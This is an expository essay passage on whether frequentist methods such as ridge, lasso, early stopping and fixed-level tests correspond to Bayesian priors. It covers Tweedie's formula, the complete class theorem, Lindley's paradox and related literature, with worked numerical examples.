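This answers the charge that anyone who uses the penalty must believe that the coefficients follow a Laplace distribution. A Bayesian could still say that the rapid fall-off of the coefficients is an assumption about the unknown signal, and that the penalty works because the assumption is true. Starck and colleagues could hardly deny that, but they can reply that the assumption is much weaker than a full probability distribution, and that they compared it with data.

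### The same prior at two noise levels

Gribonval's penalty depends on the noise as well as on the prior, which matters when a laboratory buys a more precise balance. A Bayesian then keeps the prior and changes only the likelihood. Someone with a fixed penalty, written on the scale of the negative log posterior, keeps the penalty and gives the squared errors more weight. The two procedures are the same if both report the posterior mode.

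Liu (2026), in *Can one regularizer reproduce posterior means at two noise levels?*, proved that for priors confined to a bounded range, no single penalty reproduces the posterior mean at even two different noise variances. The only exception is a prior that puts all its probability on one value. The result holds even if the penalty can have kinks or several dips.

In Liu's simplest example, the unknown is either −1 or +1, with equal probability. If the noise variance is t, an observation y is e^(2y/t) times as probable under +1 as under −1. The posterior mean is therefore

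(e^(y/t) − e^(−y/t)) / (e^(y/t) + e^(−y/t)),

which mathematicians write as tanh(y/t). This prior has no density, so it has no negative logarithm to serve as a penalty. There is nevertheless a penalty that gives the posterior mean, and it includes the term (1 − z²)/2t, where z is the estimate. The rest of it does not involve t. The penalties for variances of 2 and 3 therefore differ by (1 − z²)/12. A constant difference would not affect the estimate, but this one is 1/12 at z = 0 and disappears at z = ±1.

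Suppose the observation is 1 and the noise variance is 2. The posterior mean is tanh(0.5), or 0.46, but an analyst who reused the penalty designed for a variance of 3 would get 0.41. Liu's general proof follows the same pattern. The difference between the two penalties is positive throughout the interior of the prior's range but shrinks to zero towards the point farthest from the origin, so it cannot be constant.

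The mismatch adds little error in this example. Using the penalty for variance 3 when the variance is 2 adds 0.0020 to a mean squared error of about 0.65, and the opposite mistake adds 0.0026. A compromise penalty adds less than 0.0006 at both noise levels. Liu also mentions earlier work in which penalties learned at one noise level came close to the Bayesian answer at others. The theorem rules out an exact match, but an engineer might reasonably accept an approximate one.

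The theorem does not cover normal priors, which are unbounded, and their quadratic penalty gives the posterior mean at every noise level. Liu proves that if one penalty gives the posterior mean at every noise level in some range, however narrow, the prior must be normal (counting a single certain value as a normal distribution with zero variance). Unlike the first theorem, this result covers the Laplace prior. Ridge is the usual introduction to the idea that penalties are priors, but its close match with a prior is specific to the normal distribution.

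### A good mode in a bad posterior

With thousands of parameters, the posterior mode can be very far from the rest of the posterior. Castillo, Schmidt-Hieber and van der Vaart (2015), in *Bayesian Linear Regression with Sparse Priors*, examined the lasso for n unknown quantities, most of them zero, each measured once with a noise variance of 1. If λ is about √(2 log n), the lasso is nearly minimax, meaning its worst-case risk is close to the lowest any method can achieve.

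The full posterior under the same Laplace prior does much worse. Castillo and colleagues proved that when all n quantities are zero, nearly all of the posterior probability lies at a squared distance of at least order n/λ² from the truth. The best achievable rate is log n. For n = 10,000 and λ² = 2 log n, the two figures are about 543 and 9, up to constants.

A rough calculation shows where the distance comes from. The lasso sets every measurement smaller than λ, which is about 4.3 here, to zero. Fewer than one noise reading in 50,000 is larger, so there is an 84% chance that the lasso will estimate all 10,000 quantities as exactly zero and make no error. The Laplace prior with this λ has a variance of 2/λ², or 0.11, for each quantity. A measurement with a noise variance of 1 adds little information to such a narrow prior, so the posterior for each quantity has about the same variance. Over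 10,000 quantities, these variances add up to a squared distance of roughly 1,000.

A larger λ would narrow the posterior, but *Conditions for Posterior Contraction in the Sparse Normal Means Problem* (van der Pas, Salomond and Schmidt-Hieber, 2015) shows that the problem persists until λ reaches about √(n/log n), which is 33 in this example. The posterior would then place every large effect about 33 units too close to zero, when the noise has a standard deviation of only 1. The analyst needs a large λ for the quantities that are zero and a moderate one for those that are not, but the Laplace prior has only one λ. Castillo and colleagues attribute the lasso's success to the geometry of its mode and call the method "essentially non-Bayesian".

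This weakens the case for computing the whole posterior under a Laplace prior, as Park and Casella did to get credible intervals. Van der Pas and colleagues note that in large sparse problems, with λ at the value that suits the lasso, the resulting credible sets are too wide to be informative. Predictions also suffer. In *Adaptive Bayesian Predictive Inference for Sparse High-dimensional Regression*, Ročková (2024) studied forecasts that give a full probability distribution for new measurements, and proved that no choice of λ makes the Laplace prior's forecasts optimal for both the zero and the non-zero quantities. Small problems are much less affected. For eight coefficients, the number in Tibshirani's simulations, n/λ² and log n are 1.9 and 2.1.

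Other priors avoid the conflict. A spike-and-slab prior has separate settings for how many quantities are zero and how large the rest are. Castillo and colleagues showed that, with a suitable prior on the number of non-zero coefficients, its full posterior concentrates around the true values about as fast as the lasso converges to them. Ročková showed that a version of it also makes optimal forecasts, even when the number of non-zero quantities is unknown. Van der Pas and colleagues found that several smooth priors also work. These put a lot of probability near zero and have tails at least as heavy as the Laplace distribution's.

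Such priors were much harder to compute with than the lasso. In 2015 Castillo and colleagues put the practical limit for spike-and-slab methods at hundreds or thousands of predictors, well short of what the lasso could handle. A Bayesian who expected most coefficients to be zero could therefore use the lasso for speed without believing the Laplace prior.

### What is left of premise 2

The second premise of the case against the frequentists was that each hyperparameter corresponds to a prior. A limited version of this is true for the strength of a penalty. Once the analyst has fixed the scale and the noise variance, the penalised estimate is the posterior mode under a specific prior density, though the integral of that density may be infinite.

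Ridge with normal errors supports a much stronger version of the claim that a penalty corresponds to a prior. If a laboratory would report four-fifths of the average whatever its readings were, and the average has a noise variance of 1, then only a normal prior with mean 0 and variance 4 fits, whether the estimate is read as a posterior mean or a posterior mode. For the lasso, the Laplace prior fits if the estimate is read as a mode, but no prior fits if it is read as a mean.

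A defender of the premise could reply that a mode is a good Bayesian estimate because it minimises an expected loss of its own. Liu cites Burger and Lucka, who showed this in 2014 for a broad class of priors that includes the normal and the Laplace. But the loss that the mode minimises is generally not squared error, so their result doesn't give a Bayesian justification for choosing the lasso on the basis of low squared error.

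Step 3 of the argument, that frequentists use priors without naming them, is therefore too strong for the lasso. Its users apply a rule that a Bayesian could derive by taking the posterior mode under a Laplace prior, but they need not accept everything else the prior implies. Even if the Laplace prior is absurd, it does not follow that the lasso is faulty. A critic can still ask why the estimates should move towards zero and why λ is 4.3 rather than 2, since both choices change the answer however the penalty is interpreted.

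## Tuning settings that are not penalties

Premise 2, that each hyperparameter corresponds to a prior, must also hold for settings other than the strength of a penalty. Analysts choose when to stop a training algorithm, how many neighbouring cases to average and how to score an error. Some of these settings act almost like a familiar prior. Others match a prior exactly, but that prior changes with the data. Some match only a curve that is not a probability distribution, and a few have no obvious counterpart.

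### Stopping early

Gradient descent usually starts with all coefficients at zero and, at each step, moves them in the direction that reduces the squared error fastest. For the metal weight, each step covers a fixed fraction of the remaining distance to the average reading of 3. If the fraction is one half, the first three steps give estimates of 1.5, 2.25 and 2.625. An analyst who stops after two steps reports three-quarters of the average, much as if a penalty had shrunk the estimate.

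With several coefficients, the amount of shrinkage varies. Take some weighted combination of the inputs, such as their sum or their difference, and let v be its average squared value in the data. (The exact results use particular combinations, the eigenvectors of the inputs' covariance matrix, and v is then an eigenvalue.) If the steps are tiny and t is the step size times the number of steps, early stopping multiplies the least-squares estimate in that direction by

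1 − exp(−tv).

Ridge multiplies it by v/(v + λ). Here λ applies to the average squared error instead of the sum, so it equals the earlier λ divided by the number of observations. The table compares the two methods at t = 1.

| v | Early stopping | Ridge, λ = 1 | Ridge, λ = 0.58 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.95 |

No single λ matches early stopping in every row, but the rule λ = 1/t comes fairly close. In *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*, Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2019) proved that under this rule early stopping's risk is at most 1.69 times ridge's, whatever the true coefficients. Their proof treats bias and variance separately. Early stopping shrinks less than ridge in every direction, so it has less bias. Its multiplier is never more than 1.30 times ridge's, so its variance is at most 1.30²,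 or 1.69, times as large.

The gap is usually much smaller. In a simulation with 500 observations and 1,000 predictors, Ali and colleagues found that the lowest risks of the two methods differed by 0.4%. They averaged the risks over true coefficients with mean zero and equal variances. This matches ridge's prior, so the comparison favours ridge.

Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Comparisons in Linear Regression*, compared the methods on each problem separately instead of on average. The risk of early stopping was always at most a constant factor times that of ridge, but on some problems the risk of ridge falls much more slowly as the data accumulate, even with the best λ. In the last row of the table, where the inputs vary a lot, ridge with λ = 1 still removes 9% of the coefficient and early stopping removes almost nothing, which suggests that ridge does badly on these problems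 because the large effects are there. By contrast, *Implicit vs. explicit regularization for high-dimensional gradient descent* (2025) covers a setting in which well-tuned ridge is the best benchmark and is nearly efficient, and finds that early stopping cannot match it even with the best stopping time.

The resemblance extends beyond squared error. *Basic Inequalities for First-Order Optimization Algorithms with Applications to Statistical Risk Analysis* (Paik, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) gives bounds that link early stopping to a ridge penalty of about 1/t for any smooth convex loss, such as the one in logistic regression. Someone who stops early therefore gets roughly the predictions that ridge's normal prior would give, without using that prior.

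### A prior that changes with the measurements

The match becomes exact if each direction has its own penalty. Ridge with a penalty of q in one direction multiplies the estimate by v/(v + q). Setting this equal to 1 − exp(−tv) gives

q = v / (exp(tv) − 1).

When the noise is normal, the early-stopped estimate is therefore the posterior mean under a normal prior whose variance in that direction is s²/(nq), where s² is the noise variance and n the number of observations. Sonthalia, Lok and Rebrova showed in *On Regularization via Early Stopping for Least Squares Regression* (2024) that early stopping is equivalent to a direction-by-direction penalty for almost any schedule of step sizes.

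But v comes from the measured inputs. Suppose an engineer wants to know how many millimetres a spring stretches per kilogram. The noise variance is 1, and the engineer stops at t = 1. For the same spring, the matching prior has a standard deviation of 0.41 with ten measurements using 1-kilogram loads, 1.16 with ten measurements using 2-kilogram loads, and 0.21 with forty measurements using 1-kilogram loads.

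Ordinary ridge has a similar feature when the analyst fixes the penalty on the average squared error. With λ = ¼, the estimate for the metal weight is four-fifths of the average reading, whether there are four readings or 4,000. The laboratory is in effect adding one imaginary reading of zero for every four real ones. If the object is 6 milligrams over, the estimate settles at 4.8 as readings accumulate, whereas a Bayesian's estimate under a fixed normal prior would approach 6. The lasso's near-minimax λ also grows with the size of the problem, from about 3.0 for 100 unknown quantities to 4.3 for 10,000, so the implied prior on any one quantity depends on how many others the analyst is studying.

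Some Bayesians use such priors deliberately. The g-prior, which the econometrician Arnold Zellner introduced in 1986, is a normal prior whose spread depends on the inputs. For the spring, its variance is g times the noise variance, divided by the sum of the squared loads. If the prior mean is zero, the posterior mean is g/(1 + g) times the least-squares estimate. Setting g = 4 therefore gives four-fifths again. The prior standard deviation is then 0.63 for ten 1-kilogram loads and 0.32 for ten 2-kilogram loads. The g-prior gets narrower as the loads get heavier, unlike the early-stopping prior, which gets wider.

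A prior that depends on the loads in this way is consistent with Bayes' rule. Regression takes the inputs as given, and the engineer could write the prior down after choosing the loads but before reading any stretches, so the analysis doesn't use the responses twice. The prior is harder to defend as a description of what the engineer knows about the spring. One defence is that engineers put heavier loads on stiffer springs, so the choice of load is evidence about stiffness. This might justify the g-prior, which puts more probability on small stretches per kilogram when the loads are heavy, but it counts against the early-stopping prior, which allows for larger ones. Experimenters also tend to take more measurements when they expect a small effect, which could justify a prior that narrows as n grows.

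That defence fails if the laboratory keeps measuring. After four readings averaging 3, the rule with λ = ¼ gives 2.4, as did the original prior with variance 4. Suppose four more readings also average 3. A Bayesian who updates the first posterior gets 2.67, but the rule still gives 2.4. To reproduce that answer, the Bayesian would have to replace the original prior with a narrower one, although only the number of readings has changed. For settings like these, premise 2 is true only in the sense that, for each data set, some prior reproduces the rule's answer, and the analyst need not have held any one of those priors throughout.

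### Negative penalties

Sonthalia and colleagues point out that early stopping with large steps can imply a negative penalty. Suppose each step for the metal weight covers one and a half times the remaining distance. The first step overshoots from 0 to 4.5, which is what ridge gives with λ = −⅓, since 3/(1 − ⅓) = 4.5. The second step returns to 2.25, which corresponds to λ = +⅓. Only the estimate after two steps has a matching normal prior.

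A negative ridge penalty penalises large coefficients less than small ones. The corresponding "prior" density is proportional to exp(cθ²) for some positive c, so it grows without bound as θ moves away from zero. Its integral is infinite, like that of a flat prior, but unlike a flat prior, it is not a limit of normal densities.

A different prior could not make this estimate a posterior mean either. Suppose the analyst always reports 1.5y, where y is a measurement with noise variance 1. By Tweedie's formula, the slope of the log marginal likelihood would have to be y/2, so the marginal likelihood would be proportional to exp(y²/4). That function has an infinite integral, so no proper prior can produce it.

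This matters because negative penalties sometimes predict best, mostly when the inputs are new and the model has many more coefficients than observations. They do not help when the aim is to predict new responses at the same inputs. For that case, *Optimal ridge regularization revisited* (Timmermans and Alvarez, 2026) expresses the best penalty as the noise variance times a ratio of two positive sums, so it is positive.

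Such a model can fit its data exactly in many ways, and when λ = 0 the usual choice is the fit with the smallest sum of squared coefficients. This fit already shrinks the estimates, because thousands of weakly varying inputs each explain part of the data. In the risk bounds that Wu and colleagues use, the effective penalty is λ plus the total variance of the weak directions divided by the number of observations. If the second term alone is too large, the best λ is negative.

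Shinkyu (2026), in *Uniform Consistency of Generalized Cross-Validation for Ridge Regression*, simulated 100 observations with equal true coefficients and positively correlated inputs, so the signal lay in the direction in which the inputs varied most. The best λ averaged 1.5 with 1,000 inputs, −0.8 with 2,000 and −5.0 with 4,000. With 4,000 inputs, choosing the penalty from the data reduced the mean squared prediction error only slightly, from 1.129 with no penalty to 1.118. Noise alone contributed 1 to each error. With 2,000 inputs there was no gain.

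Freeman (2025), in *Shrinkage to Infinity*, found that multiplying the whole unpenalised fit by a constant greater than 1 can also improve predictions. This works when the inputs have very unequal variances, the signal lies mainly in the high-variance directions, and there are far more inputs than observations. The constant enlarges all the estimates by the same factor, whereas a negative ridge penalty enlarges them most where the data vary least. Freeman proved that the improvement can be a fixed proportion of the error, even when the signal is very weak relative to the noise.

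Other reports of useful negative penalties need careful reading. Kim and Oh (2025), in *A Ridge Too Far*, recommend negative adjustments for some small data sets, but they measure these from a positive starting penalty. In their main theorem the total penalty can stay positive, in which case it corresponds to an ordinary normal prior. In one of their simulations, test error was lowest (0.148) at a penalty of 0.05 and was at least 0.152 at the negative penalties.

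Kim and Oh also show that with a negative penalty, the penalised error has a minimum only if the penalty's size is less than the smallest v. With more coefficients than observations, the smallest v is zero, so the penalised error falls without limit in the directions that the data do not cover, and there is no posterior mode. Shinkyu's formula still returns an estimate because it leaves the coefficients in those directions at zero. The estimate is therefore not a posterior mode in the cases where a negative penalty predicts best.

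A Bayesian could reply that the negative penalty compensates for a poor choice of prior. Ridge treats the coefficients as unrelated, but in Shinkyu's simulation they were all equal. An analyst who suspected this could use a proper prior under which the coefficients are strongly correlated. In the extreme case, where the prior makes them all equal, there is only one number to estimate from 100 observations, and the prediction error would be about 1.01. That is a good argument for choosing a better prior, but it doesn't show that the person who used the negative penalty was using a prior.

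### Neighbours, folds and other losses

Nearest-neighbour prediction averages the k most similar cases. Suppose weather stations at kilometres 1, 2 and 4 of a road report 10, 12 and 17 degrees, and an analyst smooths the readings with k = 2, counting each station as its own nearest neighbour. The smoothed values are 11, 11 and 14.5 degrees. The reading at kilometre 2 affects the estimate at kilometre 4, but the reading at kilometre 4 does not affect the estimate at kilometre 2, because kilometre 1 is closer to kilometre 2.

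No prior produces this pattern as a posterior mean if the readings have independent normal errors of equal variance. Tweedie's formula, applied to several measurements at once, implies that the effect of one station's reading on another's estimate equals the posterior covariance of the two true temperatures divided by the noise variance. Covariance is symmetric, so the influence must be too. A Gaussian process prior can give similar predictions, with the distance over which temperatures are correlated serving roughly the same purpose as k, but it is a different method.

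The choice of k still reflects a judgement about the world. A large k makes sense if temperature changes slowly along the road, and a small one if it changes quickly. A critic of frequentist methods can therefore say that k is subjective without claiming that it is a prior.

The number of folds in cross-validation is less like a prior. The analyst splits the data into, say, five or ten parts, or folds, and predicts each part from a model fitted to the others, usually to choose a setting such as λ. Timmermans and Alvarez note that using more than two folds makes the error estimate less variable but takes more computing. An analyst might choose five folds over ten simply because the computer is slow. The number can change the answer by changing which λ is selected, but the analyst can choose it without any view about the coefficients. It is more like the number of random draws a Bayesian uses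 to approximate a posterior.

A loss function can also lack a probability model. An analyst who wants to estimate the median of a population can minimise the sum of absolute errors. This gives the same estimate as maximising a likelihood with Laplace errors, but the analyst may not think the errors follow that distribution, or any other that could be written down. The analyst then has no likelihood to combine with a prior using Bayes' rule.

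Bissiri, Holmes and Walker (2013), in *A General Framework for Updating Belief Distributions*, proposed using the loss directly:

new density ∝ exp(−w × loss) × prior density,

where w is a positive weight. They treat the choice of a new distribution as a decision that balances its expected loss on the data against its distance from the prior. They also require that updating on one observation and then another should give the same result as updating on both together. This leads them to a particular measure of distance, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and then to the formula. If the loss is the negative log-likelihood and w = 1, the formula is Bayes' rule.

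For the four weighings, the absolute errors add up to 6 at θ = 3 and 12 at θ = 0. With w = 1, the data alone give odds of e^6, or about 403 to 1, for θ = 3 over θ = 0. The laboratory's normal prior reduces these to 131 to 1. With w = ½ and the same prior, the odds are 6.5 to 1. Recording the weights in micrograms would multiply every loss by 1,000, so w has to change with the units.

Generalised updating therefore gives a Bayesian interpretation to many penalised methods that have no likelihood. But the analyst no longer has a model of how the data arose, so the update alone cannot give a probability for the next reading. The weight w also has no automatic value. In ordinary regression, the noise variance sets the balance between data and prior, and the analyst can use the model to estimate it. *Principles of Bayesian Inference using General Divergence Criteria* (2018) emphasises that the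 result keeps its meaning as a probability only if the analyst calibrates the loss against the prior. Bissiri and colleagues offer several ways of doing this, whereas earlier work on the same formula left the weight arbitrary. Bringing these losses under premise 2 thus adds another hyperparameter, w, which is not part of the prior.

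## Wald's theorem that good procedures are Bayesian

Nearest-neighbour averages and some negative penalties match no prior, so premise 2 fails if it has to cover every setting an analyst might choose. Its defenders have a more general argument about the methods worth using. In the 1940s Abraham Wald proved that, under certain conditions, a method has the lowest possible average loss under some prior if no other method beats it, meaning that no other method does at least as well at every parameter value and better at some. Statisticians call this the complete class theorem. If its conditions always held, frequentists could avoid a matching prior only by using methods that others beat.

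### Rules that nothing dominates

A decision rule is a function from data to actions. The action can be an estimate, an interval or a verdict on a hypothesis, and Rougier (2017), in *Statistical Decision Theory*, treats all three the same way. A loss function measures how bad each action is in each possible state of the world, and a rule's risk in a state is its expected loss in that state. One rule dominates another if its risk is never higher and is lower in at least one state. A rule is admissible if no other rule dominates it.

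For the metal weight, neither the plain average nor four-fifths of it dominates the other, because each has the lower risk at some values of θ. The plain average does dominate one and a half times the average, because the latter's risk of 2.25 + 0.25θ² is always above the plain average's risk of 1. No proper prior produces this dominated estimator as a posterior mean, and the complete class theorem suggests that the two facts are connected.

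A Bayesian rule can also dominate a natural frequentist one. In *Bayes with No Shame*, Polson and Zantedeschi (2026) consider a forecaster who predicts the next flip of a coin and is penalised by minus the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome. A forecaster who uses the observed proportion of heads gives tails a probability of zero after three heads in three flips, and incurs an infinite penalty if tails comes up. Any coin that can land both ways can produce such a sequence, so the average penalty is infinite for every such coin. Under a Beta(½, ½) prior, the forecast probability of heads after k heads in n flips is (k + ½)/(n + 1), or 0.875 after three heads in three, and the average penalty is always finite.

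### The proof for two states

Suppose a tester sees one observation from a normal distribution with variance 1 and must decide whether the distribution's mean is 0 (the null hypothesis) or 2 (the alternative). If the loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, a rule's risk is its false alarm rate under the null and its miss rate under the alternative. Each rule can then be plotted as a point, with its false alarm rate on the horizontal axis and its miss rate on the vertical axis.

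| Rule | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Reject the null above 1 | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| Reject the null above 1.257 | 10.4% | 22.9% |
| Reject the null above 1.645 | 5.0% | 36.1% |
| Toss a coin to choose between 1 and 1.645 | 10.4% | 26.0% |

The coin toss gives the point halfway along the straight line between the points for its two cut-offs. A biased coin can give any other point on that line. The set of achievable points is therefore convex, meaning it contains the whole line between any two of its members. The coin toss is a worse choice here than the cut-off of 1.257, which has the same false-alarm rate and fewer misses.

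Now take any admissible rule and call its point r. A rule that dominated it would lie to the left of r, below r, or both. These positions make up a quadrant with its corner at r, and no achievable point lies in the quadrant except r itself. The quadrant is also convex, and a straight line through r can always separate two convex sets that meet in this way. The line cannot slope upwards, because it would then cut through the quadrant. It must slope downwards, or be horizontal or vertical, so its equation has the form

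w₀ × false alarms + w₁ × misses = constant,

where neither weight is negative and the analyst can scale them to add up to one. Every achievable point lies on the line or on the far side of it from the quadrant, so no rule has a smaller weighted sum than r. But the weighted sum is the average risk when the null has probability w₀ and the alternative has probability w₁. The admissible rule is therefore the best rule under that prior.

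The same argument works for any finite number of states, with a plane or its higher-dimensional equivalent in place of the line. Conversely, if a prior gives every state a positive probability, the rule that minimises average risk under that prior is admissible, because any rule that dominated it would have a lower average risk.

*On Experiments* (2025) concludes that picking an admissible algorithm is equivalent to picking a prior. This is slightly too strong, because many lines can touch a convex set at a corner, which means one algorithm can be optimal under many priors. Suppose a medical test is positive for 90% of ill people and 20% of healthy ones, and both kinds of mistake are equally bad. Always believing the result is then the best rule for every prior probability of illness from 18% to 89%. A doctor who follows the test therefore reveals very little about which of these priors,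 if any, they hold.

### The prior behind a 5% test

With a normal observation the boundary is a smooth curve, so the prior is easier to determine. An observation x is e^(2x−2) times as probable under the alternative as under the null. At the usual 5% cut-off of 1.645, this likelihood ratio is about 3.6. A Bayesian who considers the two errors equally bad rejects the null when the likelihood ratio exceeds the prior odds for the null. A Bayesian would therefore use the 5% test if their prior odds for the null were 3.6 to 1, a probability of 78%.

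If the costs differ, the Bayesian rejects the null when

likelihood ratio > prior odds for the null × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss).

A tester who thinks the hypotheses equally probable, but considers a false alarm 3.6 times as bad as a miss, will use the same cut-off. An observer cannot tell from the level alone which tester chose it. *Introduction to JustifyAlpha* describes software for choosing significance levels, in which users enter the prior odds and the relative badness of the two errors separately. For a comparison of two groups of 64 people, with a true difference of half a standard deviation, the best level is about 10% if the odds are even and the two errors are equally bad.

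If the tester has 16 observations, their average has a standard deviation of ¼, and the 5% cut-off falls to 0.41. An average of exactly 0.41 is far closer to 0 than to 2, so the likelihood ratio of the alternative to the null there is about 7 in a billion. If the two errors are equally bad, the test matches a Bayesian test with prior odds of about 150 million to 1 against the null. Its miss rate is about 1 in 10 billion, but its false-alarm rate is 1 in 20. A cut-off of 1 would make both rates about 3 in 100,000.

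A tester who kept the odds at 3.6 to 1 would instead move the cut-off to 1.04, a level of 0.0016%. The 5% test is admissible at each sample size but matches a different prior each time, unless the cost ratio changes by a factor of more than 500 million. Polson and Zantedeschi point out more generally that a sequence of admissible rules may be Bayesian under a different prior at each sample size but under no single prior throughout.

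This inconsistency causes avoidable errors, which frequentists can measure. Suppose a tester receives either one observation or sixteen, with equal chances, and always uses the 5% level. The overall false-alarm rate is 5% and the overall miss rate is 18.1%. If the tester instead rejects the null whenever the likelihood ratio exceeds about 1.76, the false-alarm rate is 10% with one observation and almost zero with sixteen. The overall false-alarm rate is still 5%, but the overall miss rate falls to 11.8%. Always testing at 5% is therefore inadmissible, although each of the two tests is admissible on its own.

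Dennis Lindley and Leonard Savage similarly argued that the testing framework of Neyman and Egon Pearson leads to Bayesian conclusions. Birnbaum (1977), in *The Neyman-Pearson Theory as Decision Theory, and as Inference Theory*, criticised their argument, partly because "decision" does not clearly describe what scientists do when they interpret data. Someone reading the study with a single observation faces a false-alarm rate of 10% under the improved policy, and may not care that the rate is lower elsewhere. But Neyman had defended his confidence intervals by their success rate over a thousand different problems, and a frequentist who applies that standard to tests has a reason to prefer the improved policy.

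Other Bayesians express the inconsistency in terms of bets. In *A Rate of Incoherence Applied to Fixed-Level Testing*, Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (2002) measured how quickly such a tester is sure to lose money in a suitable set of gambles. Malinsky, in *Hypothesis Testing, "Dutch Book" Arguments, and Risk*, notes that such arguments rarely persuade non-Bayesian scientists, many of whom feel that they don't bet. That objection doesn't apply to the comparison of miss rates, which involves no bets.

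### Lindley's paradox

Lindley (1957), in *A Statistical Paradox*, showed that a result can be significant at the 5% level even though the null hypothesis remains very probable. In Lindley's version, the alternative is a whole range of values. Suppose the laboratory gives a probability of one half to the stamp on the metal weight being exact. It spreads the other half over its usual normal prior, with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. The Bayes factor is the probability density of the data under the null divided by its average under the alternative's prior. *Resolving Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox* (2025) gives a formula for the case in which this prior has the same standard deviation as a single reading, as it does here:

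Bayes factor = √(1 + n) × exp(−½t² / (1 + 1/n)).

Here n is the number of readings, and t is the number of standard errors between their average and zero. If t is 1.96, the result is just significant at the 5% level whatever n is.

| Readings | Average excess (mg) | Bayes factor for the null | Posterior probability of the null |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.96 | 0.48 | 32% |
| 100 | 0.392 | 1.5 | 60% |
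| 10,000 | 0.0392 | 14.7 | 94% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00392 | 146 | 99.3% |

With 10,000 readings, an average excess of 0.0392 milligrams would be slightly surprising if the stamp were exact. It would be much more surprising if θ came from a distribution in which errors of a milligram or two are typical. Robert (2022), in *50 shades of Bayesian testing of hypotheses*, concludes that the rejection threshold cannot stay at a constant number of standard errors as the sample grows.

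Lyons (2013) describes the problem in particle physics in *Discovering the Significance of 5 sigma*. A detector records 10 events when the null hypothesis predicts 1 and the alternative predicts 10. In a run ten times as long, the predictions are 10 and 100, and the detector records 31 events. Both results are about five standard deviations from the null, but the first favours the alternative by about 1.2 million to 1, and the second favours the null by about 120 million to 1. Lyons thinks the threshold for rejecting the null should become stricter as data accumulate, but sees no obvious way to do this, and physicists tend to keep the threshold fixed.

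The philosopher Deborah Mayo would rather keep the 5% level and change how results are interpreted. In *P-values overstate the evidence against the null* (2014), she points out that a test becomes more sensitive to small discrepancies as the sample grows, so the same p-value indicates a smaller discrepancy. For the 10,000 readings, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0 to 0.078 milligrams. A laboratory that reports this interval will not mislead anyone into thinking the stamp is badly wrong. Her reply still does not supply a single prior that matches the 5% level at every sample size.

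The Bayesian answer also has a weakness, because it depends heavily on the width of the alternative's prior. If that prior's standard deviation were 20 milligrams instead of 2, the posterior probability of the null after 100 readings would be 94% instead of 60%. Widening the prior without limit would push it to 100%. Robert (2013), in *On the Jeffreys-Lindley's paradox*, therefore reads the paradox partly as a warning against using improper priors in tests. The paradox also arises only if the prior puts a lump of probability at exactly zero. Few manufacturers could make a weight that is exactly 100 grams, and Robert notes that replacing the exact value with a small interval avoids the problem.

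### When there are infinitely many possible values

The proof for two states extends to any finite number of states, but θ can take any value on a line. *Aggregation of Pareto optimal models* (Hamze Bajgiran and Owhadi, 2021) gives a geometric proof for compact parameter sets, which for a set of numbers means closed and bounded. The proof also requires every risk function to be continuous and the set of achievable risks to include its lower boundary. Without such conditions, an admissible rule may have no matching prior.

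The plain average of the four weighings is an example. It is admissible under squared error, but the only prior that gives it as a posterior mean is the flat one, which is not a probability distribution. Duanmu and Roy (2016), in *On Extended Admissible Procedures and Their Nonstandard Bayes Risk*, survey two traditional ways to repair the theorem. One is to include limits of Bayesian rules, such as the plain average, which the posterior mean approaches as a normal prior grows wider. The other is to allow improper priors, such as the flat one.

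Both repairs have drawbacks. A limit of Bayesian rules can be inadmissible. The plain average is such a limit, and the James–Stein estimator dominates it when there are three or more unknown means. Improper priors cover all admissible rules only under further conditions, which hold for estimating a normal mean under squared error. No prior, proper or improper, gives the lasso as a posterior mean, because the lasso estimate stays at zero over a range of measurements. The lasso is therefore inadmissible under squared error, even for a single measurement.

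Duanmu, Roy and Schrittesser (2021), in *Admissibility is Bayes Optimality with Infinitesimals*, restored the equivalence using nonstandard analysis, which extends the number system with infinitely large numbers and infinitesimals, which are positive but smaller than every ordinary positive number. They proved that a rule is admissible exactly when it has the lowest average risk, among ordinary rules, under a prior that gives every parameter value a positive, possibly infinitesimal, weight. The result does not require compactness or continuity.

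Duanmu and colleagues start from the finite theorem, which covers finitely many parameter values and random mixtures of finitely many rules. Nonstandard analysis provides "hyperfinite" sets, which can contain every number on a line but still obey the formal laws of finite sets. They place all the ordinary parameter values in one such set and all the ordinary rules in another, and apply the finite theorem to them. To show that an admissible rule remains admissible in this enlarged problem, they proved that a finite list of parameter values is always enough to show that no mixture of finitely many rules dominates it. For the converse, if another rule dominated the Bayes rule, it would have lower risk at some parameter value with positive weight, and therefore lower average risk, if only by an infinitesimal.

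Such priors are hard to read as beliefs. Duanmu and Roy's earlier paper shows that, under a normal prior with an infinitely large standard deviation, the plain average has an average risk within an infinitesimal of the best possible. But this prior gives only an infinitesimal probability to θ being within any ordinary distance of zero. A laboratory that reports the plain average for a 100-gram object presumably doesn't believe that the object is almost certainly off by more than a tonne.

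### Steinhardt and Yudkowsky

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, accepts the theorem but argues in *A Fervent Defense of Frequentist Statistics* that it doesn't help anyone choose a method. He says it identifies local optima, rules that can't be improved in one state without doing worse in another, but doesn't show which of them are good. A laboratory that reports an excess of 50 milligrams whatever the balance shows has an admissible rule. The rule has zero risk if θ is 50, and it is the best rule under a prior that puts all its probability on 50. If θ is 0, its risk is 2,500, while the inadmissible rule of reporting one and a half times the average has a risk of 2.25.

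Rougier points out that knowing a rule is inadmissible does not oblige anyone to switch to a particular admissible rule, because the admissible rule may not dominate the inadmissible one. For the lasso, the theorem guarantees that a better rule exists under squared error but does not identify one. Hamze Bajgiran and Owhadi add that checking whether a given rule is admissible can be difficult, since nobody can go through all the priors.

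Steinhardt also says that many frequentist methods do not correspond to any prior and often perform well. When a frequentist method does correspond to one, he credits the frequentist principle used to choose it, such as minimising worst-case risk. His example of a method whose guarantee needs no prior comes from online learning, where a forecaster tries to do nearly as well as the best of many advisers.

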